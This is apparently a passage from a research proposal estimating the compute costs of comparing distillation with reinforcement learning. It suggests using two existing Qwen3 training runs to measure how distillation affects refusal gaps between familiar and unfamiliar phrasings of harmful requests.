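The pretraining rows assume a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters, trained at half the efficiency of a dense one. Most of the money goes to the dense model it is compared with, which has 7 billion parameters. Models this small might behave differently from large ones, so a null result would not rule out an effect in a model the size of R1.

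Replacing the reference answers with reinforcement learning would make the comparison with distillation more realistic but far more expensive. Alibaba reports that reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 17,920 GPU hours, while distilling a larger model's output probabilities into it took 1,800. At $2 per GPU hour, 24 reinforcement learning runs would cost about $860,000.

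Alibaba has already done the training for one such comparison, however. Both runs started from the same partly trained model and used only mathematics and code problems, so they differ mainly in training method. Alibaba published their scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. If it kept both models, it could give each one 600 harmful requests in a familiar and an unfamiliar form, as an inexpensive first measurement of how distillation affects the gap in refusal rates between the two forms.
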